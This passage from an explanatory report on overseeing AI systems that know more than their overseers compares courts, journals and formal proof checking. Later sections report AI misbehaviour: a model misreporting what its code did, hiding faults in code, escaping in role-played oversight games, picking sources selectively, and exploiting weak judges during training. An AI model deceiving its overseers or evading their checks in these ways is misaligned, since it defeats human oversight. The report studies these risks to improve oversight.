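An invented subject would solve several of these problems. Researchers could write a handbook for thirty imaginary drugs, with doses, interactions and rules about which drug to stop first. No overseer's education would give them an advantage, and a computer program could work out the right answers from the rules, so the study would need no experts. The model would always have the handbook. The researchers would vary whether the overseer can read it too, and whether the model runs on a low or a high reasoning setting.

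| | Overseer has the handbook | Overseer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning setting | Equal knowledge, model reasons less reliably | Model knows more, reasons less reliably |
| High reasoning setting | Equal knowledge, model reasons as well or better | Model leads in both |

Before starting, the researchers should quiz the model on single entries to confirm that the low setting weakens its reasoning but not its recall. They should also choose questions so that the model is right 75% of the time in all four conditions, which gives every overseer the same reason to trust it. The high setting will need harder questions to bring accuracy down to 75%, so a separate group should answer all the questions alone to measure their difficulty.

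Each wrong answer would have a label, hidden from the overseers, that marks its error as a false premise or an invalid inference. The main results would be the share of each kind of error that overseers correct and the share of right answers that they change to wrong ones. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between correction rates of 35% and 50%, the experiment would need about 170 wrong answers per condition. If each person judges twelve answers, three of them wrong, that means 57 people per condition and 228 across the four conditions, or somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

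If people without the handbook correct invalid inferences nearly as often as people with it, sound reasoning is useful even to overseers who lack the facts, and overseers should spend most of their time checking steps. If only people with the handbook can correct them, overseers should get the relevant facts before judging any step. If people correct few invalid inferences even with the handbook and the model on its low setting, overseers' advantage in reasoning is too small in practice to build a method on.

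## How courts, journals and mathematicians review experts

People had to decide how far to believe experts long before they had AI systems to oversee. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and can't become an expert before choosing between them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use:

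- the arguments the experts give, and how they answer each other's
- agreement from other experts
- the opinion of people qualified to assess experts, including the credentials they award
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Goldman expects a novice to get only limited help from the experts' arguments. Most of the premises are what he calls esoteric, meaning only an expert can tell whether they are true. A novice may also be unable to judge how strongly technical evidence supports a conclusion, which is a less hopeful view than the one behind step checks. The novice can still notice which expert answers objections and which one doesn't, but a practised speaker can answer objections well and still be wrong.

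Agreement between experts is stronger evidence when they judge independently. Suppose each of two experts endorses a claim 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false, and the novice starts out undecided. One endorsement makes the claim 75% likely, since 0.90/(0.90 + 0.30) = 0.75. A second, independent endorsement raises the probability to 90%, but it stays at 75% if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says. If the experts are two AI systems that learned from much the same text, the second endorsement adds less than an independent one would, and if they are two copies of one system, it adds almost nothing.

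Goldman argues that novices can sometimes check an expert's track record, even though they lack the expertise to judge the original claims, because some esoteric claims become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can work out when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Track records are the one kind of evidence that is easier to collect about AI than about people, because an overseer can give a system a thousand questions with known answers, and no human expert would agree to answer that many. The record applies only to the version and setting tested, and to the kinds of questions that somebody could mark.

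A novice can find out whether a human expert has a paying client, and the expert may have a reputation or a licence to lose. An AI system's interests are harder to judge, because its biases come from its training and it loses nothing when it is wrong.

### Why a proof persuades and a fact does not

Social psychologists have studied when a group adopts the right answer after one of its members proposes it. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, call an answer demonstrable if four conditions hold. The group must share a system of rules, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. The members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer. The member who is right must have the ability, time and motivation to show them that it is right.

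Laughlin and Ellis found that a group generally needed only one correct member to solve a mathematical problem. In earlier research on vocabulary and general knowledge, groups usually needed two correct members to get the answer right. If each person in a group of five has a 30% chance of knowing the answer, at least one will know it 83% of the time, but at least two will know it only 47% of the time.

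People cannot prove by argument a fact such as how far apart to take rilpivirine and an antacid. This may be why group discussion did not make people more accurate in the experiments by Carro and colleagues.

Whether something can be demonstrated depends on the audience as well as the subject. A proof in advanced geometry is demonstrable to geometers, but a lay overseer does not meet the third condition and can judge the proof little better than an unfamiliar fact.

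### What a judge can keep from a jury

In the federal courts of the United States, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert at all. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls a qualified expert to show that four things are more likely than not:

- The expert's knowledge will help the jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
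- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The judge is usually a novice in the expert's subject. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether the expert's method can be tested and has been, whether it has been through peer review, how often it gives wrong results, whether any standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. Several of these questions concern credentials and track record, so the judge doesn't need to follow the science to answer them.

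*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned the inference experts drew from their evidence. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, developed lung cancer after working with fluids that contained PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals. His experts concluded that PCBs had promoted the cancer. They relied partly on studies in which infant mice injected with massive doses developed a different type of cancer. They also cited four studies of workers. In one, the researchers declined to conclude that PCBs had caused the deaths they saw. Another found an increase in lung cancer that was not statistically significant, a third did not mention PCBs, and the workers in the fourth had also been exposed to other possible carcinogens.

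The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great, and need not accept a connection that rests only on the expert's word. A patient judge who knows some statistics but has no training in oncology could find most of the gaps in Joiner's case by reading the cited studies and comparing them with the claim.

Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, objected to judging the studies one at a time. Scientists who assess health risks often weigh many studies together, and these can jointly support a conclusion that none supports alone. The same objection applies to any overseer who rejects an argument because each piece of evidence is weak. But an overseer who isn't an expert may have no good way to tell a reasonable judgement about the whole from an unsupported one.

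### Whether judges and jurors notice flawed science

*The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000) tested whether judges can evaluate scientific evidence as *Daubert* requires. Florida judges received a description of a psychologist's study that one side wanted to use in a sexual harassment case. Some read about a sound study, while others read about a version with no control group, a confounding factor, or a researcher whose expectations could have influenced the results. The versions also differed in whether the study had passed peer review. Neither the flaws nor the peer review significantly affected whether judges would admit the evidence.

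*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001), which surveyed 400 state judges at about the same time, suggests one reason. Only 5% of the judges showed a clear understanding of what it means for a theory to be testable, and only 4% showed a clear understanding of what an error rate is. Most still considered these ideas useful for deciding what evidence to admit.

In both studies the judges worked alone from short descriptions. In a real hearing, the other side's lawyers point out the missing control group, often with an expert of their own. The Supreme Court counted on such opposition to expose weak evidence that reaches a jury. *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (Levett and Kovera, 2008) tested this on mock jurors, who read a trial transcript in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. Some transcripts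 had no opposing expert, some had one who gave standard testimony for the prosecution, and some had one who criticised the defence expert's methods.

The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of the defence expert whether or not the research was flawed. Guilty verdicts became more common, even when the opposing expert never mentioned the flaws. Suppose jurors believe 70% of experts, whether their testimony is sound or flawed. An opposing expert who lowers both rates to 50% will look useful in an experiment that includes only flawed testimony, although jurors have become no better at telling flawed testimony from sound.

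Debates between AI systems carry the same risk. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judges that benefited from a critic could test its objections, for example by tracing what a program did with a given input. Jurors can't run such tests, and a lay overseer who reads two AI systems arguing about pharmacology is more like a juror than like those judges.

### The proposed rule for machine-generated evidence

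US rule-makers have tried to extend the tests for human experts to AI. Proposed Rule 707, as Law360 reports it, covers machine output that one side offers without an expert witness, such as a program's analysis of whether two works are similar enough to infringe copyright. The output would have to satisfy Rule 702 if a person giving the same opinion would have to. Basic scientific instruments would be exempt.

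The rule is not in force. Public comment closed in February 2026. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the advisory committee noted growing concerns about the rule in May, and in June the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the advisory committee planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn, and that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Officials are now close to shelving the whole project on AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

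A statement in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) objects that judges would have to translate terms made for human witnesses into terms for models and algorithms. It is unclear what counts as "sufficient facts or data" for a system trained on much of the internet. A judge can ask a toxicologist which studies an opinion rests on. A language model will also produce an answer to that question, but the answer may not describe how the model reached the opinion.

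Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, thinks existing rules handle most cases, because experts already have to show that the AI tools they use are reliable. Bellin sees a gap for witnesses who are not experts, according to the abstract printed in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). No rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The officer would be repeating the conclusion of a system that has more knowledge than anyone in the room, and the other side would have nobody to cross-examine about it.

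### Planted errors in journal manuscripts

Scientific journals send manuscripts to reviewers who work in the same field, so any gap in knowledge between reviewer and author should be small. Researchers have deliberately put errors into manuscripts to find out how many of them reviewers catch.

*What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (Schroter and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* received three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors, or 29%. Some reviewers then received training. The average rose to 2.71 on the second paper and 3.0 on the third, but the training itself had only a small effect.

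Journals usually ask more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each had a 29% chance of finding any given error, independently of each other, at least one of them would find it 64% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are easier to find than others and reviewers tend to find the same ones. The 29% figure may also understate how many errors reviewers can find, since a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws may see no reason to list the rest. That can't fully explain the low rate, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did.

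In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial and sent it to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal. Of the 203 who replied, 68% failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions, although they knew enough to do so. A lay overseer who compares the last paragraph of an answer with the evidence above it might catch something that a specialist looking for technical faults has missed.

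Journal reviewers see a finished paper and mostly trust its data, as an overseer does with an AI system's premises. But they also rely on the author being an accountable person who wrote the paper slowly, whereas an AI system can produce a hundred papers in the same time.

### Expert grading of the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 still marked as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that a checker built into Aletheia judged 212 of the answers potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded these by hand and reached a definite verdict on 200.

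| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the answers that had passed Aletheia's own check were wrong. Of the 63 valid solutions, about four in five addressed the wrong question. Often a technical term had more than one accepted meaning, and Aletheia used the one that made the problem trivial. A reader who checked every step of such a solution would have accepted it.

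Most first-round graders were not specialists in the problem's field. Their job was to narrow down the candidates quickly, and they left 27 for the specialists. An organisation that oversees AI could divide the work the same way, as long as it accepts that the first round will throw out some good answers.

The specialists spent most of their time finding out whether somebody had already solved each problem and whether its wording was what Erdős meant, rather than checking whether the solutions were correct. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as they searched, and Feng and colleagues considered none of the four worth a research paper on its own. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had already answered one problem, and the paper's authors seem not to have noticed.

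Even correctness was not always clear-cut. One solution appealed to "standard comparison theorems" at an important point. Four of the five mathematicians who graded it accepted this and one did not, and discussion did not resolve the disagreement.

These results are for a system from late 2025. *FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) still describes many of the problems AI had solved as obscure and within reach of known techniques, but it names notable exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture.

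### First Proof

The First Proof project tests AI on questions that mathematicians have answered in their research, but whose answers they haven't yet published. The answers therefore can't be in a model's training data, and the graders know what a correct one looks like. Its first round, in February 2026, was informal. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts judged about five of ten solutions by an internal OpenAI model to be correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six by Aletheia.

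The second round, in June, worked like journal review. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten problems to four systems and had 30 specialists grade the 39 solutions without knowing which system wrote each one. At least two referees read each solution. If a solution had a mathematical error or gap, it needed only minor revisions when the referee would trust a competent mathematician to make the correction without seeing it again, and major revisions otherwise. An overseer could use the same test to decide which faults justify sending an answer back.

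| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The Princeton team reported technical faults that had corrupted its run.

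The referees often found that a solution explained routine steps in great detail but hurried over the hardest one, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the result. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem nearly identical to the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. Checking each step would have missed the error, because the rest of the proof followed easily and validly from that theorem. Someone checking the citation would have caught it, and would have needed only enough mathematics to see that Proposition 9.1 was about something else.

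Another of ChatGPT's errors was much harder to see. In a problem about random processes, it cited a real result that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere. The problem was difficult entirely because of that distinction, and the editors say a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

The referees spent two days together at Harvard grading the AI solutions. In *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) notes that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. Howlett also quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, who called grading AI solutions "a painful, thankless task".

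By the third round, in October, the systems were much better at mathematics. First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems and that ProofCouncil, which now ran on Astra, solved nine. The organisers had begun to subtract points for wrong answers, so a wrong answer scored lower than no answer. Citations had improved less. Referees found them adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, made major errors in every solution it submitted.

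First Proof is more favourable to the overseer than most real cases, because the referees were specialists and somebody had already solved each problem. Its most useful lesson for people who know less than the system is that the hard step is often the one with the shortest explanation, so a reference cited there is worth looking up.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model spent an average of about three hours on each result. If refereeing took half a year per paper, the collection would need about 360 years of review.

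OpenAI warned in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) that some results without a formal proof might have problems. A day after releasing the collection, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). By 10 October it had repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on that scale as normal for research mathematics.

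About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. The author of a Lean proof writes the definitions, the theorem and every inference as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each inference follows from the ones before it. Lean therefore does the job of the perfect step checker in the earlier worked example. It checks every line and doesn't accept the phrase "standard arguments" in place of missing steps.

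Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains what people still have to check. Most importantly, they must check whether the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives two lines of Lean that look like this theorem but are false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement as well-formed, although it would reject any proof of it.

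A mistranslation that makes the theorem trivially true is more dangerous, since Lean will accept its proof. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a certain kind of set reaches a maximum, so that some point is at least as high as every other. If the translator swaps "some" and "every", the statement becomes "for every point, some point is at least as high". This is true of any function, because every point is at least as high as itself.

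Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's collection that come with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did. In one manuscript, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean file is only a corollary from that manuscript. By mid-November, nobody had compared the code with the paper for many of the other theorems, although Xena's post gives no reason to expect mismatches there.

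Even reading a theorem's formal statement can be a large job. When the company Axiom Math had AI formalise the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, the definitions needed just to understand the theorem took up about 5,600 lines. One writer who posted about the project had met nobody who had checked all the definitions, and thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works.

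Someone has to compile a Lean proof to check it. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem filled 13 million lines, and one writer could compile it only after the company lent them a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean's kernel, the program that checks each proof, may also have bugs, and developers found one in 2026. A reader should also check that the code adds no axioms, because Lean will accept anything that follows from them.

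An AI translator can introduce errors of its own, especially when it is rewarded for code that compiles. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) gave a translating agent access to Lean's error messages. More of its statements then compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones failed a test of whether they kept the original meaning. A translator can also correct a mistake that should have been caught, as happened in *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs. One student multiplied two matrices of incompatible sizes. The code would not compile until the translator fixed this, so Lean checked a step the student had not written. Experts judged that 22 of 117 incorrect steps were translated unfaithfully, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones.

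A faithful translation may not be enough either if the original problem is ambiguous. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that an AI system produced a Lean proof in January, when the wording on the Erdős problems website was vague and nobody was sure what Erdős had meant. Lean could check the proof, but not whether it answered the question Erdős intended. Feng and colleagues add that only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, which limits what a system can build on if it has to write everything in code.

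An overseer who knows less than the system can leave a proof's thousands of inferences to Lean and check only that the formal statement matches the ordinary sentence it is meant to express, though this still takes someone who can read both. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority, and that people don't know the result until they have studied the proof. Friedman is describing the understanding that mathematicians want from a proof. An overseer who only needs to know whether to rely on the result can settle for a good authority, and Lean has a better track record than any human referee.

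Most subjects have nothing like the software that checks formal proofs in mathematics. In medicine, for example, there is no formal language for stating that a patient should stop methotrexate, and no proof checker to reject a faulty argument for it.

### AI as a referee of human papers

Mathematicians now also use AI to check each other's work. In a study described in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to pick out the main theorems of recent papers and search for counterexamples. They then had each counterexample verified and graded by severity.

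| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, although the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 6.0% | 1.5% |

Gehrunger thinks the drop most likely occurred because authors had begun to run such checks themselves before posting. More than a quarter of the later papers acknowledged using AI. A less reassuring possibility is that some of the later papers contain arguments written by AI, and models may be worse at detecting the kinds of errors they make themselves. The figure for major errors in the later group is based on only two papers, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

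Counterexamples are convenient for an overseer because they can take great skill to find but often need only a calculation to check, such as dividing 95 by 5. They can't reveal a gap in the proof of a true theorem. They also work only against claims that a single case can refute. One patient for whom medical advice was wrong doesn't refute the claim that the advice is right for most patients.

### Loosening review in stages

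Medicine often relies on track records, and Utah has begun to do the same with AI. On 5 October 2026, the state started a pilot in which a system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without the patient visiting a doctor (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after they are made, and from then on reviews only a weekly sample.

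Suppose the system makes a harmful choice for one patient in 200. There is a 61% chance that the first 100 patients would include no such case, so a clean first stage is weak evidence that the system doesn't make errors this rare. The chance of no such case among all 500 is only 8%. If the weekly sample then covered a tenth of the prescriptions, it would miss nine in ten of the harmful ones.

These figures assume that the physician recognises every harmful choice. The studies of people who saw an AI's answer before judging it suggest that the physician may miss some, especially after dozens of correct prescriptions in a row. Utah could test this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue, as Schroter and colleagues did with manuscripts.

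The physicians know at least as much about acne as the system needs to, so the pilot isn't an example of overseeing a more knowledgeable system. Its staged release and limit on harm would still be useful in overseeing one. The short list of skin treatments limits the harm the worst mistake can do while the system's record is still short. Patients can also see whether their skin has cleared, so the outcome is as easy to check as Goldman's eclipse prediction. The record covers only one version of the system treating one condition, so a new model or a longer list of drugs should restart the staged release at the first patient.

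## What happens as the system's reasoning improves

Checking inferences gains less when nearly all of them are valid. Take the earlier worked example again, with six premises that are each true with probability 0.98, but suppose that a better system makes valid inferences 99% of the time instead of 85%. Without any check, the probability that all six premises and all four inferences hold is

0.98⁶ × 0.99⁴ = 0.886 × 0.961 = 0.85.

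The checker is the same as before. It catches 80% of invalid inferences and wrongly flags 5% of valid ones. The share of passing inferences that are valid is now

(0.99 × 0.95) / (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.20) = 0.998,

so all four inferences in an accepted argument are valid with probability 0.992, and everything in it holds with probability 0.886 × 0.992 = 0.88. The check that used to raise this figure from 46% to 77% now raises it from 85% to 88%.

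False alarms do not become rarer in the same way, because the checker still flags one in twenty valid inferences. It sends back 21% of arguments, and all four inferences were valid in 84% of those.

| Inferences valid | Everything holds, no check | Everything holds, after the check | Rejected arguments whose inferences were all valid | Faulty accepted arguments with a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
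| 85% | 46% | 77% | 19% | 49% |
| 95% | 72% | 85% | 49% | 75% |
| 99% | 85% | 88% | 84% | 94% |

Out of 1,000 arguments from the weaker reasoner, the check removes 422 faulty ones and 86 that are entirely correct. Out of 1,000 from the stronger reasoner, it removes 53 faulty ones and 158 correct ones. Twenty of those 53 have a false premise but no invalid steps, and the checker removes them only because it mistakenly objects to a valid step.

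A more careful checker could still help. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5% of valid inferences, the share of rejections that involved sound reasoning would drop from 84% to 38%. The 89% limit set by the premises would still apply.

As the last column of the table shows, about half of the faulty arguments that got through with the weaker reasoner contained a false premise, compared with 94% with the stronger one. An overseer who checked the six premises instead of the inferences, with the same skill, would raise the probability that every premise and inference holds from 85% to 94%. This check would also produce many false alarms. It would return a third of all arguments, and 71% of those would have only true premises.

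The example keeps the premises at 98% accuracy, although a newer model may also get more facts right. Better reasoning can help a system correct some of its facts, since it can notice when two of its beliefs conflict. But reasoning can't supply a fact that the system never learned and can't derive, such as how a particular doctor combines two strengths of ramipril.

### Attention when errors are rare

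The calculation also assumes that the overseer stays as alert as before. Someone who judges 50 inferences a day will see seven or eight invalid ones if the system is right 85% of the time, but only one every two days if it is right 99% of the time. Using a checker's flags to direct attention does not solve this, because more of the flags are false alarms when the system reasons better. With the weaker system, 26% of flagged inferences are valid, and with the stronger one, 86% are. An overseer who finds that six out of seven flags are false alarms is likely to start dismissing them.

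This can happen to specialists. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming the few runs in which a grader had flagged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. At first, peralice suspected bugs in the grader, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported what its code did.

If boredom cut the checker's catch rate from 80% to 40%, 86% of accepted arguments would contain no errors, compared with 85% of unchecked arguments. The overseer would still return a fifth of the answers, so the process would look as strict as before. Recchia and colleagues cite a review which found that automation bias gets worse when people have more to keep in mind, as they do when checking long arguments from a strong system.

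Planting errors, as in the journal experiments, would show what share of them overseers catch and give overseers something to find. But the planted errors have to resemble the system's own mistakes, which become harder to imitate as they become rarer.

### What each method loses

An overseer can check a system's reasoning step by step only if the steps are written down. Suppose a patient's record lists a painkiller by its brand name, and the system immediately warns against taking it with methotrexate. The system may have combined two facts without writing down either, that the brand contains an anti-inflammatory and that anti-inflammatories interact with methotrexate. A lay overseer can't tell whether the system left out a true fact or guessed. The missing steps may be in private notes that the system wrote before its visible answer, or the model may have combined the facts in its internal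 calculations and left no text at all.

The overseer can ask for the missing steps. If they are true and valid, they support the conclusion, whether or not the system used them. But asking takes time, and the overseer has to ask more often as the system becomes able to do more in one leap. Requiring a fixed format can also hurt performance. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and told it to set out its visible solutions in numbered steps of limited length. Its accuracy peaked lower than that of a model without the format, and then deteriorated quickly. They suspect that the format used up capacity the model needed for the mathematics. The result concerns training, so it doesn't show that a single request for numbered steps makes an answer worse.

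Repeating a question becomes less useful as random errors disappear. In the earlier example, asking five times and accepting only unanimous answers lowered the error rate from 15.0% to 11.4%. Suppose a better system always answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 10 at random and always gets the other 40 wrong. Asking five times now lowers the error rate only from 4.5% to 4.1%. Asking about the consequences of an answer can still expose the errors on those 40 questions, but a system that reasons well will correctly derive the consequences from its mistaken belief, so its answers will all be wrong but consistent with each other.

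An overseer can also have a second model check the first, but this works badly if the two make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues raised this concern about correlated errors in 2025. Suppose two older models are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, independently of each other, and give the same wrong answer half of the time when both are wrong. If the overseer accepts an answer only when the models agree, it accepts five wrong answers. Now suppose two newer models are each wrong on only 20 questions, but the second repeats 12 of the first one's errors. The overseer now accepts 12 wrong answers, more than twice as many as before, even though each model makes a fifth as many mistakes.

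Researchers need to measure whether models' errors become more alike as the models become more able, and the answer will depend on how similar the models' training was. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, people's errors overlapped less with a model's than two models' errors did with each other, which is one reason to keep a person among the checkers.

Citation checks depend less than other checks on the system being a poor reasoner. Whether a cited page contains the correct interval between taking rilpivirine and an antacid doesn't depend on how well the system reasons. Citations also seem to improve more slowly than reasoning, judging by the third round of First Proof.

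As a system's reasoning improves, it gets better at choosing sources. Suppose 20 studies have tested a treatment and six found a benefit. Three studies picked at random would all report a benefit less than 2% of the time, so three favourable studies look like strong evidence. But a system that picks them on purpose can produce them every time. An overseer who opens all three will find that each exists, is relevant and supports the claim. The overseer has to check for omitted sources instead, for instance by asking a second system to argue the other side from the same literature, or by looking for a review that lists every study.

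### How teams and overseers fare against stronger systems

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experimental studies of people working with AI, published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise the results, people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when people outperformed the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

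One would expect this from overseers who can't tell which answers to overrule. The losses came mainly in tasks where the team had to make a decision, which is the overseer's job, while teams tended to gain when creating content. The average loss is less certain for newer systems, because Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The studies also differed in many ways besides whether the human or the AI was stronger, so the pattern doesn't prove that a given team will go from gaining to losing as the AI's lead grows. The pattern is consistent with Recchia's reanalysis of the first sandwiching experiment, in which he traced part of the team's gain to facts that people knew and the model didn't.

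Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, the Houdini, from getting away with something. From the results they gave every model two ratings for each game, one in each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

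1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard who is 400 points behind therefore wins one game in eleven, or 9%.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on votes between pairs of chatbot answers. They expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then to rise steadily, and to level off once further intelligence brings no advantage. Results from a simple counting game roughly fit this pattern. Skill rose with general ability until models found the perfect strategy, and models more capable than that played no better.

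From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
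| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is close to the result expected with no oversight at all, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Debate seems to do far better than the other games, but a player making random moves would hardly ever win those.

How quickly each side improves is more informative than the percentages. In debate, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' rating stayed level, presumably because each debater faced an equally skilled opponent. A human overseer's ability stays roughly the same from one generation of models to the next, so the debaters' level rating means that stronger debaters at least do no harm when a human is judging.

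In the code game, by contrast, the opponent's rating rose faster than the overseer's. Stronger models more often managed to write a fault that worked, but they were no better at hiding it. Overseers missed about the same share of working faults from weak models as from strong ones.

The estimates come from small games between models from early 2025 or before, in which the opponents misbehaved because the researchers told them to. They also rely on votes for likeable chatbot answers, which are a loose measure of intelligence. The estimates are better for comparing kinds of task than for predicting the odds for a real system.

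Engels and colleagues also ask whether a chain of overseers could help, with a trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In one of their examples, the system is 500 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, but the game favours the overseer by 200 points when both are equally able. That leaves the system 300 points ahead in the game, and direct oversight succeeds 15% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 43% of the time, and both succeed 0.43² = 18% of the time. With two models between them, the whole chain succeeds 16% of the time. Chains can help much more than this in games that strongly favour the overseer. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps appear to be no use where the game favours the system being overseen.

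### Training a model against a weaker judge

Overseers also shape the systems they judge, because developers use their verdicts in training. A model can then learn to exploit any fault in those verdicts. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing. Similarly, the judges in Khan's experiments with consultants did worse as the consultants became more persuasive.

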